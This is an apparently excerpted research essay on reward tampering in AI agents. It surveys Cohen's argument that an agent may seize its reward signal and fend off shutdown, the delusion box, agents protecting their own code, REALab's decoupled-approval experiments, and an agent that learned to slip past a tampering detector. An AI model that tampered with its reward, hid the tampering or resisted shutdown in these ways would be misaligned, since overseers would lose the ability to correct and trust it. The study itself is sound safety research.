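Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) reach a similar idea in *AI in a vat*, starting from a practical problem. They want to test AI agents in simulated worlds before deployment, but accurate simulations take a lot of computing power. So they ask how much of the world a simulation can leave out without making any difference to the agent. The title refers to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which gets all its sensations from a computer and may have no way of noticing.

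They define an agent's interface as the collection of probabilities

$$p(y_{0:t}\mid a_{0:t})$$

for outcomes given actions, where an outcome can include both an observation and a reward. A world model, in their sense, is a process with hidden states that produces those probabilities, and many different world models can produce the same interface. There is always at least one, whose state is simply the whole history so far. They compare it to Funes, the character in Borges's story who cannot forget anything.

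Two histories can count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions for every possible sequence of future actions. Merging such histories gives a smaller model called the ε-transducer, which is the smallest model whose states contain only information from the past. Any other model of that kind reduces to the ε-transducer when the states that behave alike are merged. If two agents had the same interface and predicted perfectly, their beliefs would reduce to the same model even if they explained their experience in completely different terms.

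In the camera example, the wire matters to the agent's predictions only once the agent can do something to it. Suppose the box always shows 0.6, the agent perceives only its reward, and its actions are to work, put up the paper or take it down. One could simulate this world in great detail, with light, voltages and memory chips, but the smallest predictive model has just two states, "covered" with reward 1 and "uncovered" with reward 0.6. Nothing in it corresponds to the wire. If we then give the agent wire cutters and no means of repair, we have to add a third state, in which the reward is 0 from then on.

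Rosas and his co-authors also find that one can sometimes shrink a model further by allowing negative "probabilities" inside it. The model still gives correct probabilities for outcomes, but its states no longer describe situations that the world could be in. An agent with such a model might predict the result of every experiment on the reward chain without containing anything an engineer could identify as its belief about the camera. To find out which hypothesis such an agent acts on, it seems better to examine what it predicts for different actions than to look for a label inside it.

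Rosas and colleagues say that an agent could not distinguish the compressed world from a full simulation, however smart or powerful it was. This holds as long as the interface stays fixed. A brain in a vat, for example, can't affect the computer that supplies its inputs. If an agent found a way to affect the machine running its simulation, it would have effects that the designers had left out of the interface, and the result would no longer apply. So greater intelligence alone doesn't make the proximal hypotheses distinguishable, but it may help an agent discover that it can affect more of the chain than anyone thought.

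### Why not just change the memory cell?

When the podcast hosts asked about an agent editing its own code, Cohen at first assumed the camera hypothesis. One host objected that under an even more proximal hypothesis, the edit would be rewarded. The other host compared such an edit to operating on one's own brain. The first host was unpersuaded, since changing a line of code probably takes less skill than taking over the world.

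Cohen then accepted the nearer hypothesis for the sake of argument and supposed that the agent believes its reward is the value in a certain memory cell. The agent could set that value to the maximum today, but it would expect people to notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day. To keep its reward at the maximum, it would also have to stop people from ever overwriting the cell or running a different program on the computer. According to Cohen, doing both could be optimal, but changing only the cell would not be optimal under any hypothesis.

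The host suggested that the agent might change the cell first and take over later. Cohen replied that the agent would run a real risk of shutdown if the change had noticeable effects, and that a change without such effects would matter little strategically.

The hosts also suggested that the agent might repair itself so that it cared about the box again. Cohen said that the agent would then have to reject hypotheses that its observations gave it no reason to reject, and that it might lose all its reward if one of them was right. The hosts then suggested that the agent might erase its memories of low rewards. Cohen could think of no hypothesis that fits the past data and implies that forgetting would increase reward. Both answers assume that the agent judges a change to itself by the hypotheses and the goal it has before the change.

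Cohen's reply can be extended to an agent that is still unsure, after the paper test, whether the camera, the wire or the cell is the source of its reward. A 1 in front of the lens produces a 1 at every later link, so leaving the paper up works under all three hypotheses, whereas rewriting the cell works only if the cell is the source. The agent can therefore leave the paper in place and guard everything from the lens inward without finding out which hypothesis is true.

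It would gain from finding out only if a shorter stretch of the chain were easier to guard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guarding everything from the lens inward gives an average reward of 0.99 per step, and that guarding the computer alone gives 0.999 if $\mu_{\text{cell}}$ is true. The agent has 10,000 steps left, and a test takes ten of them with no reward. If $p$ is its belief in $\mu_{\text{cell}}$, the test pays when

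$$9{,}990\,(0.99+0.009\,p)>9{,}900,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>0.11 .$$

With the same horizon, and giving up the same amount to run the test, the earlier test of the box against the camera was worth running at a belief of about 0.15%. The difference is that the earlier discovery could raise the reward from 0.6 to 1, while this one only reduces what the agent gives up for defence.

For an agent that plans far ahead, the exact location of the source of its reward has little effect on the danger. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes the agent building "a fortress around its camera" against asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. On the memory-cell hypothesis, the agent would build the fortress around a computer instead, and would face the same three threats.

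Cohen's reply works less well for agents with short horizons. If shutdown will come tomorrow and the agent cares only about the next hour, it can change the cell and leave the people alone. The threshold for trying is also lower. In the earlier example, an agent with 25 steps left had no reason to run a ten-step test. If changing the cell takes only one step, the threshold for an agent with $H$ steps left is $1.5/(H-1)$, or about 6% when $H$ is 25. A nearer source can make tampering worthwhile for agents that would have left the camera alone, though it does not give them a reason to take over the world.

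Where in the chain the agent interferes also affects whether people notice. They can see a sheet of paper in front of a camera, but they may not notice a changed memory cell. An agent that has secretly fixed its reward at 1 might do best to keep working so that nobody has a reason to inspect it. Cohen treats an unnoticed change as unimportant because the agent still has to deal with people in the end. That is reasonable for predicting what the agent will finally do, but someone who hopes to catch it early would want to know where in the chain to look.

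### Why is a thought about the chair and not the light?

When someone looks at a chair across the room, light travels from the chair to the eye and makes cells in the retina fire, which produces a brain state. That state depends on the light and the retinal activity as reliably as on the chair. Yet the person sees a solid object at a distance. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out, they would not try to walk over and sit on it. The problem of distal content, from which Cohen took the terms "distal" and "proximal", is to explain what makes the state represent the chair rather than the light or the retinal activity.

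The philosophers' problem is different from Cohen's. They assume that the thought is about the chair and ask why. Cohen asks which prediction about reward an agent will come to accept, and AIXI can predict numbers without any theory of what its hypotheses are about. But the philosophers' answers bear on the natural hope that a better arrangement of reward channels could make the reward represent the distant thing and keep the agent's attention on it.

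Fred Dretske's answer starts from what he calls indication. A state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if, given normal background conditions, the probability of $C$ given $R$ is one. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. It no longer does if squirrels start ringing doorbells because people have begun making them out of nuts. Since a representation must be able to be wrong and indication can't be, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, like a heart that cannot pump.

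Dretske saw a difficulty in the case of certain ocean bacteria. Oxygen harms them, and they contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, which in their waters means down toward sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions and that they failed, or equally that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field and that they worked perfectly.

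A second route to the same feature does not settle whether an inner state represents that distant feature or a nearer signal. Suppose the bacteria could also find oxygen-free water by sensing darkness. Neither the magnetic field nor the darkness would then be present every time, but Dretske noticed that one could still say the inner state indicates "magnetic north or reduced light". To rule this out, he required that the creature be able to learn any number of new routes to the same feature. There would then be no complete list of nearer signals for the state to represent, and the routes would have only the distant feature in common.

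### An agent with several reward channels

Designers could try something similar with rewards. Suppose a camera films the number on the box, a microphone picks up a voice reading it aloud, and a person types it in. The machine takes the median of the three readings as the reward. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent puts a 1 in front of the camera, the readings are 1, 0.6 and 0.6, so the reward is still 0.6. This time the result refutes the camera hypothesis but is consistent with the distal one.

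If the agent also plays a recording of someone saying "one" into the microphone, the readings are 1, 1 and 0.6. The reward becomes 1, and the distal hypothesis fails. The hypothesis that reward equals the median of the three readings passes both tests. It corresponds to "magnetic north or reduced light" in the bacteria example.

The extra channels do have some value. The agent now has to interfere with two of them at once, which is harder and easier to notice. They also reduce the evidence that the agent gets by accident. Suppose each channel gives a wrong number on one step in a hundred, independently of the others. With a single camera, an agent that had some other view of the box would see the reward depart from the displayed number about ten times in 1,000 steps, without running any experiment. With three channels, two have to fail together before the median can be wrong, and the probability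 of at least two failures is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.0003,$$

or about three times in 10,000 steps.

Dretske's full answer would have the designers keep adding channels, so that no list of them was complete. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list of routes is complete then. Dretske might have appealed to routes the creature could have learned, but Loewer was unsure whether this would work.

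An artificial agent has a more immediate problem, because it receives one reward at each step and all its channels must therefore meet somewhere in the machine. The hypothesis "reward equals the number stored in the memory cell where the channels meet" is short, and it gets no longer when the designers add a channel. Adding channels makes it harder to believe that reward comes from any one sensor, but it doesn't weaken the memory-cell hypothesis. An animal's sensory routes also meet somewhere, but the meeting point is the inner state whose meaning we wanted to explain, so saying that the state represents itself wouldn't help. An artificial agent's memory cell, by contrast, is an object the agent might be able to find and change.

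Another objection to Dretske's requirement is that it also rules out inborn perception. If only a creature that can learn new routes can represent something distant, then an inborn sensory system can't do so by itself. Dretske later stopped requiring learning for all content, but still required it for the kind that explains behaviour. A reward channel built in by engineers looks more like an inborn sense than a learned one, so under his earlier theory an agent with a single fixed channel would have no definite distal content.

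### Can function fix what the reward is about?

Ruth Millikan holds that a representation's content is the condition that had to hold, historically, for its consumers (the systems that use it) to do their job. The bacteria's swimming mechanism kept their ancestors alive by taking them to oxygen-free water, and the magnetic field was of no use by itself. So the content is oxygen-free water, and a bacterium that follows a bar magnet upward has been misled. Millikan maintained in 1989 that how a representation is produced is irrelevant to its content, so adding reward channels would not change what the reward represents.

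Karen Neander starts from the systems that produce the representation. She takes the function of a biological part to be whatever earlier parts of that type did that led natural selection to favour them. Her later answer to the problem of distal content is that the visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round. This account fits the case of several reward channels well. The camera, the microphone and the typist are means to one end, which is easier to identify because they have so little else in common.

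Both theories could support the claim that the reward is about the number on the box, at least if the designers' purposes take the place of natural selection. An agent that covered the lens would then be producing a false representation. But that wouldn't stop the agent, because its calculation would still add up the numbers it receives, just as the bacterium follows the magnet even if its inner state represents oxygen-free water. On a theory of this kind, tampering can count as a mistake by the standard of what the signal is for, but the theory gives the agent no reason to care about that standard.

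According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to teleological theories of content is that they can't assign determinate functions, and so can't assign determinate contents. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that existing accounts don't solve the problem and proposes a new version based on explanation. The title recalls a standard example, in which a frog snaps at passing flies. The frog's visual state could represent food or a small dark moving thing, since its ancestors ate by snapping at small dark things. What the reward represents is similarly ambiguous at the far end of its chain. The designers wanted to track the number on the box as a means of making the world better, and perhaps they wanted a better world as a means to something else. Neander's distinction moves the content outward from the camera, but we need a further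 reason to stop at the box.

Another objection to theories like Millikan's comes from Swampman, a creature physically identical to a normal human that is created when lightning strikes a swamp (Artiga 2012). Many people feel that Swampman would have thoughts, because he would behave and talk as we do, but on these theories he has none, since he has no history of selection. Jesse Prinz tries to avoid this by counting what would cause a state in nearby possible worlds. Applied to reward, his approach makes the answer depend on which worlds are near, because the box determines the reward in worlds where nobody touches the camera but not in worlds where the agent holds up a sheet of paper.

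Suppose a computer produces, by chance, an exact copy of a trained agent, including its stored history and hypotheses. On a purely historical theory of representation, the original's reward may represent the number on the box while the copy's represents nothing. Yet if placed in the same room, both would predict the same rewards for the same actions and have the same reason to test the camera.

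## What do agents do when their sensors, reward registers or memory are part of the world?

Most of the formal and experimental work on tampering studies agents that fall between AIXI, which computes its choices outside the world, and a robot, which computes them inside it. These agents are partially embedded: they still make their choices outside the world, but their actions can change some of their parts, such as their sensors or the place where their reward is stored. Because their way of choosing stays fixed, theorists can prove things about them and engineers can build them in a simulator.

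### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents modeled on AIXI control over their own percepts. They divided the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, which includes a reward, and the agent receives

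$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent supplies as part of its action. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that its actions program such a device, so it has to find out.

In the camera example, the inner environment's reward is the number on the magic box, and a sheet of paper over the lens acts as a crude program that turns every number into a 1. Under $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ the agent's reward is what the inner environment produced, and under $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ it is what comes out of the delusion box. Ring and Orseau assume, for simplicity, that nothing in the inner environment can see the program, so the agent runs no risk of people noticing what it has done.

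They compared four agents that plan in the same way but have different aims. The first is the reinforcement learner, which adds up rewards. Let $P$ be its probability that the world contains a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is one and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

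$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.6, the bound is about 71%. That is much higher than the 0.15% at which a ten-step test of the camera was worth running, partly because the bound makes every assumption against the box. It assumes that an agent gets no reward for trying to use a box that isn't there, and that honest work in a world without a box always gets the maximum reward. The bound also compares two permanent policies, whereas a short trial puts much less reward at risk.

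A goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It scores one point the first time its observations satisfy a built-in goal, and each step of delay halves the point's value. Suppose that reaching the goal honestly takes 20 actions, but five observations faked by the delusion box would satisfy it. If $P$ is the probability that the box works, the agent prefers the box when $P\cdot 2^{-5}>2^{-20}$, or when $P$ is above about 0.003%. The agent is vulnerable even without a reward signal because its goal is about what it observes. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends model-based utility functions, which depend instead on the agent's model of its environment, as the natural way to avoid wireheading.

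The third agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next percept. It programs the box to produce something monotonous and then predicts that. To do so it only needs to learn that the box exists, and it makes fewer wrong predictions learning this than it would learning how the rest of the world works.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge. Its score rises as its history rules out more hypotheses, so it looks for percepts that it cannot predict. It can learn little from the output of a program it wrote itself, beyond the fact that the delusion box exists. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent will not use the box consistently, though they call their results "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them have full proofs.

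In Cohen's example, a knowledge-seeker would have a reason to hold up the sheet of paper, since the result refutes a hypothesis. It would then believe $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ as firmly as the reinforcement learner does, but it would have no reason to leave the paper there. An agent that believes the proximal hypothesis is led to seize the signal only if it is trying to make the signal high.

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, compares the agents that take control of their inputs with the rats of a 1954 experiment, which could stimulate the reward circuitry of their own brains. Ring and Orseau draw a similar comparison with drug use, but they point out that their reinforcement learner stays aware of its surroundings. It can falsify the reward alone and let the rest of each observation through, so it can still see a threat coming. The goal-seeker and the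 predictor have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the real world.

### Agents that can lose their own code

The agents so far lose nothing by deluding themselves, because nothing can harm them. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside the inner environment, where both the agent and its surroundings can overwrite it. The program is now part of the world, but an infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs it, including any changes made to it.

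They consider a simple case in which the program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the delusion box output a reward of 0. An optimal reinforcement learner sets its reward to 1 and keeps it there, so it receives 1 while its program is intact and 0 once the simpleton replaces it. An agent whose only task was to preserve its own code would receive the same scores, so the two agents behave identically.

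This resembles the last steps of Cohen's argument, though the reasoning is different. Once the agent can get a high reward without effort, all it has left to plan for is protecting that reward. But the equivalence depends on what the simpleton does. If the replacement program left the delusion box set to 1, the original agent would expect the same total whether or not it survived and would have no reason to resist. Cohen's agent treats the people around it as a threat because it expects that being switched off will end the reward.

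An earlier companion paper studied agents that can rewrite themselves, and found that such an agent can become mortal, meaning that it can change its code so that it no longer pursues its utility. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a bargain of this kind, in which one action brings a higher reward than anything else the agent could do but leaves it able to take only some default action afterward. A utility maximizer accepts the bargain. If it was wrong about the offer, it gets very little and can no longer do anything about it.

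With the earlier numbers, an agent with 10,000 steps left gets a total reward of 6,000 by working. Accepting the gambit gives a reward of 1 per step if the gambit is genuine and nothing otherwise. The agent should therefore accept when its probability $p$ that the gambit is genuine satisfies $10{,}000\,p>6{,}000$, or $p>60\%$. The threshold for testing the camera was 0.15%, because an agent that found the distal hypothesis to be true could take the paper down and go back to work. Accepting the gambit also tests between two hypotheses, but the agent can't use the answer because accepting destroys it.

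The threat of losing its code can also stop an agent from experimenting. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action, and then restores it. An agent that wants only to survive will eventually consider deletion likely enough that it never takes the action again. If the action later became harmless, the agent would not find out. The same could happen in the sheet-of-paper example if the agent had come to suspect that touching the camera would make it lose its code.

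The other agents respond to mortality in different ways. The goal-seeker might hide or negotiate until it can use the delusion box safely. The predictor is worse off because it needs information to stay alive, but any new information may bring prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker still does not delude itself, but it becomes more timid.

### When does an agent keep its goal?

If an agent can rewrite its program, it can also rewrite what it is trying to achieve. The hypotheses about the camera, the wire and the memory cell gave no clear prediction for this case. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent, when it evaluates a plan, anticipates what the modification will do and judges the resulting future by its current utility function.

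An invented example shows why both conditions matter. An agent with 10,000 steps left earns 0.6 per step by working and 0.1 by doing nothing. It could rewrite its goal so that every step counts as 1 whatever happens. It would then have no reason to work.

If the agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, the rewrite is worth 10,000 to it and honest work only 6,000, so it rewrites its goal. If it uses its current goal but fails to foresee that its later self will stop working, it expects 6,000 either way, so it doesn't care whether the rewrite happens and may make the change by accident. If it uses its current goal and foresees that it will sit idle after the rewrite, it values the rewrite at only 1,000 and refuses it.

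Cohen's replies in the podcast, about an agent that might repair its own values or erase its memories, assumed an agent of the last kind. But the result means only that such an agent keeps whatever goal it already has. If the goal is a high number in the percept, the agent can keep that goal and still cover the lens, and it will even guard the goal against designers who want to change it. Self-modification is "harmless" in the sense that it adds no danger beyond those the goal already poses.

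*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) questions whether the usual argument for goal preservation applies to embedded agents. It points out that self-modification is hard to avoid in a complex environment and can happen indirectly, such as when an agent influences its operator or exploits a bug. An agent of limited intelligence may well fail to foresee such a change, in which case the first of Everitt's two conditions fails.

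### True feedback and observed feedback

To study tampering by experiment, researchers need to measure the difference between the reward an agent received and the reward it should have received. The usual framework for reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rules for moving between states, and a single reward function. The agent always receives what that function returns, so the framework cannot represent a difference between the two rewards.

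Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, therefore define a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. Feedback here means any information that guides learning, such as a reward or a demonstration. At each step the agent takes an action $A_t$ in state $S_t$, and may send the supervisor a query $K_t$. The supervisor's answer is the true feedback

$$D_{t+1}=\delta(S_t,K_t).$$

The agent never sees this answer. What reaches it is the observed feedback, written with a tilde. A corruption function $c$ produces it from the supervisor's answer, the query and the new state of the world:

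$$\tilde D_{t+1}=c(D_{t+1},K_t,S_{t+1}).$$

The agent can influence the corruption because the new state depends on the agent's latest action. A separate reward function $r$, used only to evaluate the agent, measures how well it performs the intended task.

In this notation, the distal hypothesis is that $\tilde D$ always equals $D$, and the proximal hypothesis is that $\tilde D$ equals whatever the physical device holds when the agent reads it. The two hypotheses differ in every state where $c$ changes the feedback.

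Kumar et al. argue that corrupting an output is no milder than corrupting the supervisor, because rewriting the function that computes the feedback is no different from falsifying its output at every step if the agent observes the same numbers either way. An experimenter can treat the two as equivalent for the same reason that an agent cannot tell apart hypotheses that predict the same percepts.

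### A reward made of two blocks

REALab is a set of simulated 3D worlds, built on the Unity game engine, in which an avatar walks around collecting apples. It has no reward channel, so all feedback reaches the agent through "registers", physical objects in the same world as the apples. Earlier researchers, including Majha and colleagues in 2019, had built tampering environments as gridworlds, simple simulations on a map of squares that run quickly. In REALab, Kumar and colleagues wanted tampering to follow from the ordinary physics of the world, without a special rule allowing it.

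The main register consists of a base block and an offset block, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. Suppose the base block is at 0. To store a reward of 1, the system puts the offset block at 1. If the agent shoves the offset block to 5, the register reads 5 until the system stores the next reward, which moves the block back to its proper place and removes the error.

Moving the base block permanently distorts the reward, because the system always places the offset block relative to where the base block originally stood. If the agent pushes the base block to −10, a reward of 1 still puts the offset block at 1, so the distance between the blocks is 11. Every later reward is also 10 too high. In the running personal-assistant example, the first kind of push corresponds to getting one false rating from a user, and moving the base block corresponds to permanently changing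 the user's preferences.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a training method intended to remove the incentive to tamper. The first of its two parts is approval, a score the supervisor gives for how good an action is, including its long-term consequences, instead of a reward for what just happened. The agent can then pick the action with the highest expected approval at each step without planning ahead. They call this myopic optimization.

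Approval alone doesn't remove the problem, because an action that corrupts the feedback also corrupts its own score. The second part, decoupling, deals with this. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or push a block, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads next. An agent that receives feedback on the action it takes will read 1 for working and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push. A decoupled agent instead asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. Suppose it takes each action half the time. When it asks about working, it reads 1 if it was working and 11 if it was pushing, for an average of 6. When it asks about pushing, it reads 0 or 10, for an average of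 5. Working averages 1 more than pushing, which is the true difference between their scores.

The proof follows the same idea. Assume that corruption adds an amount $c_{s'}$ that depends on the new state $s'$ but not on the query $k$. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each action directly, makes an average update of

$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

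The last term splits into two factors because the agent draws the query independently of the action that led to $s'$. The second factor is zero for any policy, since probabilities add up to 1. The corruption therefore drops out, and the average update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval.

### What happened in the Unlock Door task

In Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 point each lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. Uesato and his colleagues trained neural-network agents for about 100 million steps, and the standard reinforcement learner for three times as many hours. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

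| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, reward delivered outside the world | 6% | 14.8 |

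Q-learning estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. The agent in the last row received the true reward directly, so it had nothing to gain from touching the blocks. Its 6% tampering rate, which serves as a baseline for the other agents, presumably comes from accidents such as bumping into a block on the way to an apple. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than this baseline.

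The standard agent ignored the apples and went straight to the registers and carried them off, because moving a block changed its observed reward far more than any apple could. The agents that learned from ordinary approval gathered apples as intended until they came close to a register, then picked it up or threw it. They didn't plan ahead, so they tampered only when an opportunity arose. The short-sighted agents in the earlier calculations would do much the same.

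The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labeled examples. It lowered the agent's reward when it detected signs of tampering and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. It caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that it had not been trained on. Yet an agent trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Such training could easily mislead designers, because tampering might become rare at first and then only seem to stop once the agent had found a way around the detector.

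Most of the improvement in the table came from replacing rewards with approval, which lowered the figure from 78% to 26% or 18%. Decoupling then roughly halved the 26% and cut the 18% by two-thirds. The approval scores were also unusually good, because they came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true reward and that could already do the task. A human would have to judge actions that the agent never took, and might often judge them wrongly. Each figure is an average over only two training runs, but the approval agents' results differed by less than three percentage points between runs, so the effect of decoupling is unlikely to be due to chance.

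The proof also assumes that the corruption is the same whatever the query. Uesato and colleagues call this assumption too strong for many real settings, since it fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the feedback only for queries about themselves. One example would be an assistant that persuades its user that persuasion is good. In the example with two actions, suppose that pushing the block adds 10 only to answers about pushing. If the agent pushes with probability $\varepsilon$, it reads an average of $10\varepsilon$ for pushing and 1 for working. Training favors working as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 10%, but above that it makes pushing ever more likely. The researchers suspect that decoupled approval may still avoid tampering if such actions are rare enough at every step, but they left the proof to later work.

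### What the experimenter keeps out of reach

These 2020 experiments show that neural-network agents will learn to tamper when tampering is within reach and yields more reward than the task. They are weaker evidence for Cohen's account of how an agent comes to tamper, because nothing in them indicates that an agent formed two hypotheses and tested them. When the registers were too far from the apples, the agents never explored enough to discover that tampering was possible, and the researchers had to adjust the distance. An agent that reasoned about the origin of its reward, as Cohen's first assumption requires, would presumably have investigated the registers even at that distance.

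In REALab, $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ and $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ make different predictions, and anyone can check which one a given reward fits because the simulator stores the true feedback where the agent cannot change it. Without that stored feedback, the table could not include a column of true returns. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to maintain its feedback device, but they can measure the corruption and compare it with a baseline.

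Outside a simulator, such a record may be expensive or missing. In one example, an AI runs a trading firm whose assets are hard to value, and it finds small changes to the profit calculation that make the result too high. The firm could check by selling everything. If assets it valued at a million dollars sold for only ten dollars, it would know the calculation was wrong. But selling everything regularly costs so much that the firm may lose a great deal before it finds out. The assets still have a true value, so the hypotheses still differ, but the designers no longer have a cheap way to tell them apart.

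The REALab paper describes the platform as only partially embedded, because its agents cannot alter their source code or the internal activity of their networks. It contrasts REALab with Botworld, an earlier platform whose agents are made of the same parts as everything else, with no sharp boundary around them. When a REALab agent moves a block, its learning process therefore always stays intact and can register what happens next.

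### A test that alters its own record

The sheet of paper refuted $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ because the agent received a 1, kept it in its history and updated its weights. Suppose the history is stored on a disk in the same room as the camera, and the experiment might disturb the disk.

Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* studies agents whose memory is part of the world. The environment supplies the agent's whole memory at each step, and the agent chooses its next action based on that memory, whether or not it is accurate. The environment cannot change the rule the agent uses to choose, so the setup isolates the effect of false memories.

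The mildest failure is forgetting. If the agent expects the record of the test to survive with probability $s$, and expects to go back to work having learned nothing if it doesn't, the expected total from the earlier calculation becomes $5{,}994+3{,}996\,p\,s$. The test is then worth running when $p$ is above about $0.0015/s$. With a one in ten chance of keeping the record, the agent must give the proximal hypothesis a probability of about 1.5% instead of 0.15%. If the record is sure to vanish, the test only lowers the expected total.

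An agent that does not foresee the loss may do worse. If its memory returns to exactly its state before the test, and it always makes the same choice from the same memory, it will keep repeating the test. Orseau and Ring prove a related result with a simple world that records the agent's second action, resets the agent's memory, and from then on gives a reward only when the agent takes a different action. An agent with a fixed rule repeats the recorded action forever and gets no reward, while an agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability gets a reward half the time.

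The agent can get around forgetting without a coin by leaving the paper in front of the camera. Even if it then remembers only rewards of 0.6, it will receive a 1 at every step from then on, and each 1 is new evidence. The result of the experiment remains in the room after it is gone from the disk, although the room can be interfered with too.

A false record is more damaging than a missing one. Suppose the agent receives a 1 but the disk stores a 0.6. The updating rule multiplies weights by the probabilities of the *recorded* percepts, so the proximal hypothesis loses nearly all its weight even though the experiment confirmed it. An agent like AIXI cannot guard against this, because the history is a fixed input to its formula and none of its hypotheses is about whether that history is true.

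One could give the agent hypotheses about its memory as well. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that holding up the paper also causes the disk to store a 1, whatever reward arrived. If $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ is true, the record will show a 1 in any case. If $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ is true, it will show a 1 with probability $\varepsilon$. On reading a 1, the agent should therefore multiply the odds in favor of $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ by

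$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Even odds become a hundred to one when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and stay even when $\varepsilon = 1$. In the second case, the two hypotheses still make different predictions about the reward that arrives, but they make the same predictions about everything the agent will ever be able to consult, so the experiment no longer separates them for that agent. Uesato and his colleagues encounter the same limit in training, where an agent can learn nothing from feedback if the corruption function always replaces it with a constant.

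An agent can sometimes notice that its memory is false. It knows its own policy, so it can check whether it would have taken the recorded actions. If it wouldn't have, someone or something has altered the record. Orseau and Ring show how easily an environment can alter the memory without failing this check. The environment lets the agent act for a while, deletes the last part of the memory, changes the final observation in what remains and continues from there. The agent would have taken every action still on record, so the check finds no error. An agent with a trustworthy watch could still detect the change, because the memory would be too short for the time that has passed.

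Even with a watch, the reinforcement learner and the predictor can be deceived without limit in some worlds, because their behavior eventually becomes predictable and an environment that can predict an agent can give it convincing false memories. The knowledge-seeker never becomes predictable, so Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can falsify this agent's memory only a finite number of times before the agent could tell, though they note a gap in the argument.

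An agent that takes the possibility of false memories seriously has a harder problem. It no longer knows how many steps it has taken or what it did in them, only what its memory $m$ now contains. To weigh its hypotheses it needs the probability that each would have produced $m$ at some time or other, and that depends on what the agent did earlier, which depends in turn on what it remembered then. Orseau and Ring cut the regress short by counting every possible sequence of past actions equally:

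$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_{q}\;\sum_{t}\;\sum_{a_{1:t}\,:\;q(a_{1:t})_t=m} w_q\,\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma\,|\mathcal A|^{t}}.$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of available actions, and the innermost sum covers the action sequences after which $q$ leaves the agent with memory $m$. The factor $\gamma_t$ gives later times less weight so that the sum over all times is finite, and $\Gamma$ is the total of these factors.

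The formula's answer depends on how steeply it discounts later time steps, and nothing in the agent's evidence settles that choice. If $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ would produce the present memory mostly at early steps and $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ mostly at late ones, a steeper discount favors $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ and a flatter one favors $\mu_{\text{dist}}$. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities. The formula also gives equal weight to pasts in which the agent did things it would never have chosen to do. To weight them properly, the agent would have to use its current policy as evidence about its past. But if the environment can rewrite the agent's code as well as its memory, the agent may have had a different policy then.

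## Does the choice survive when the agent also predicts its own actions?

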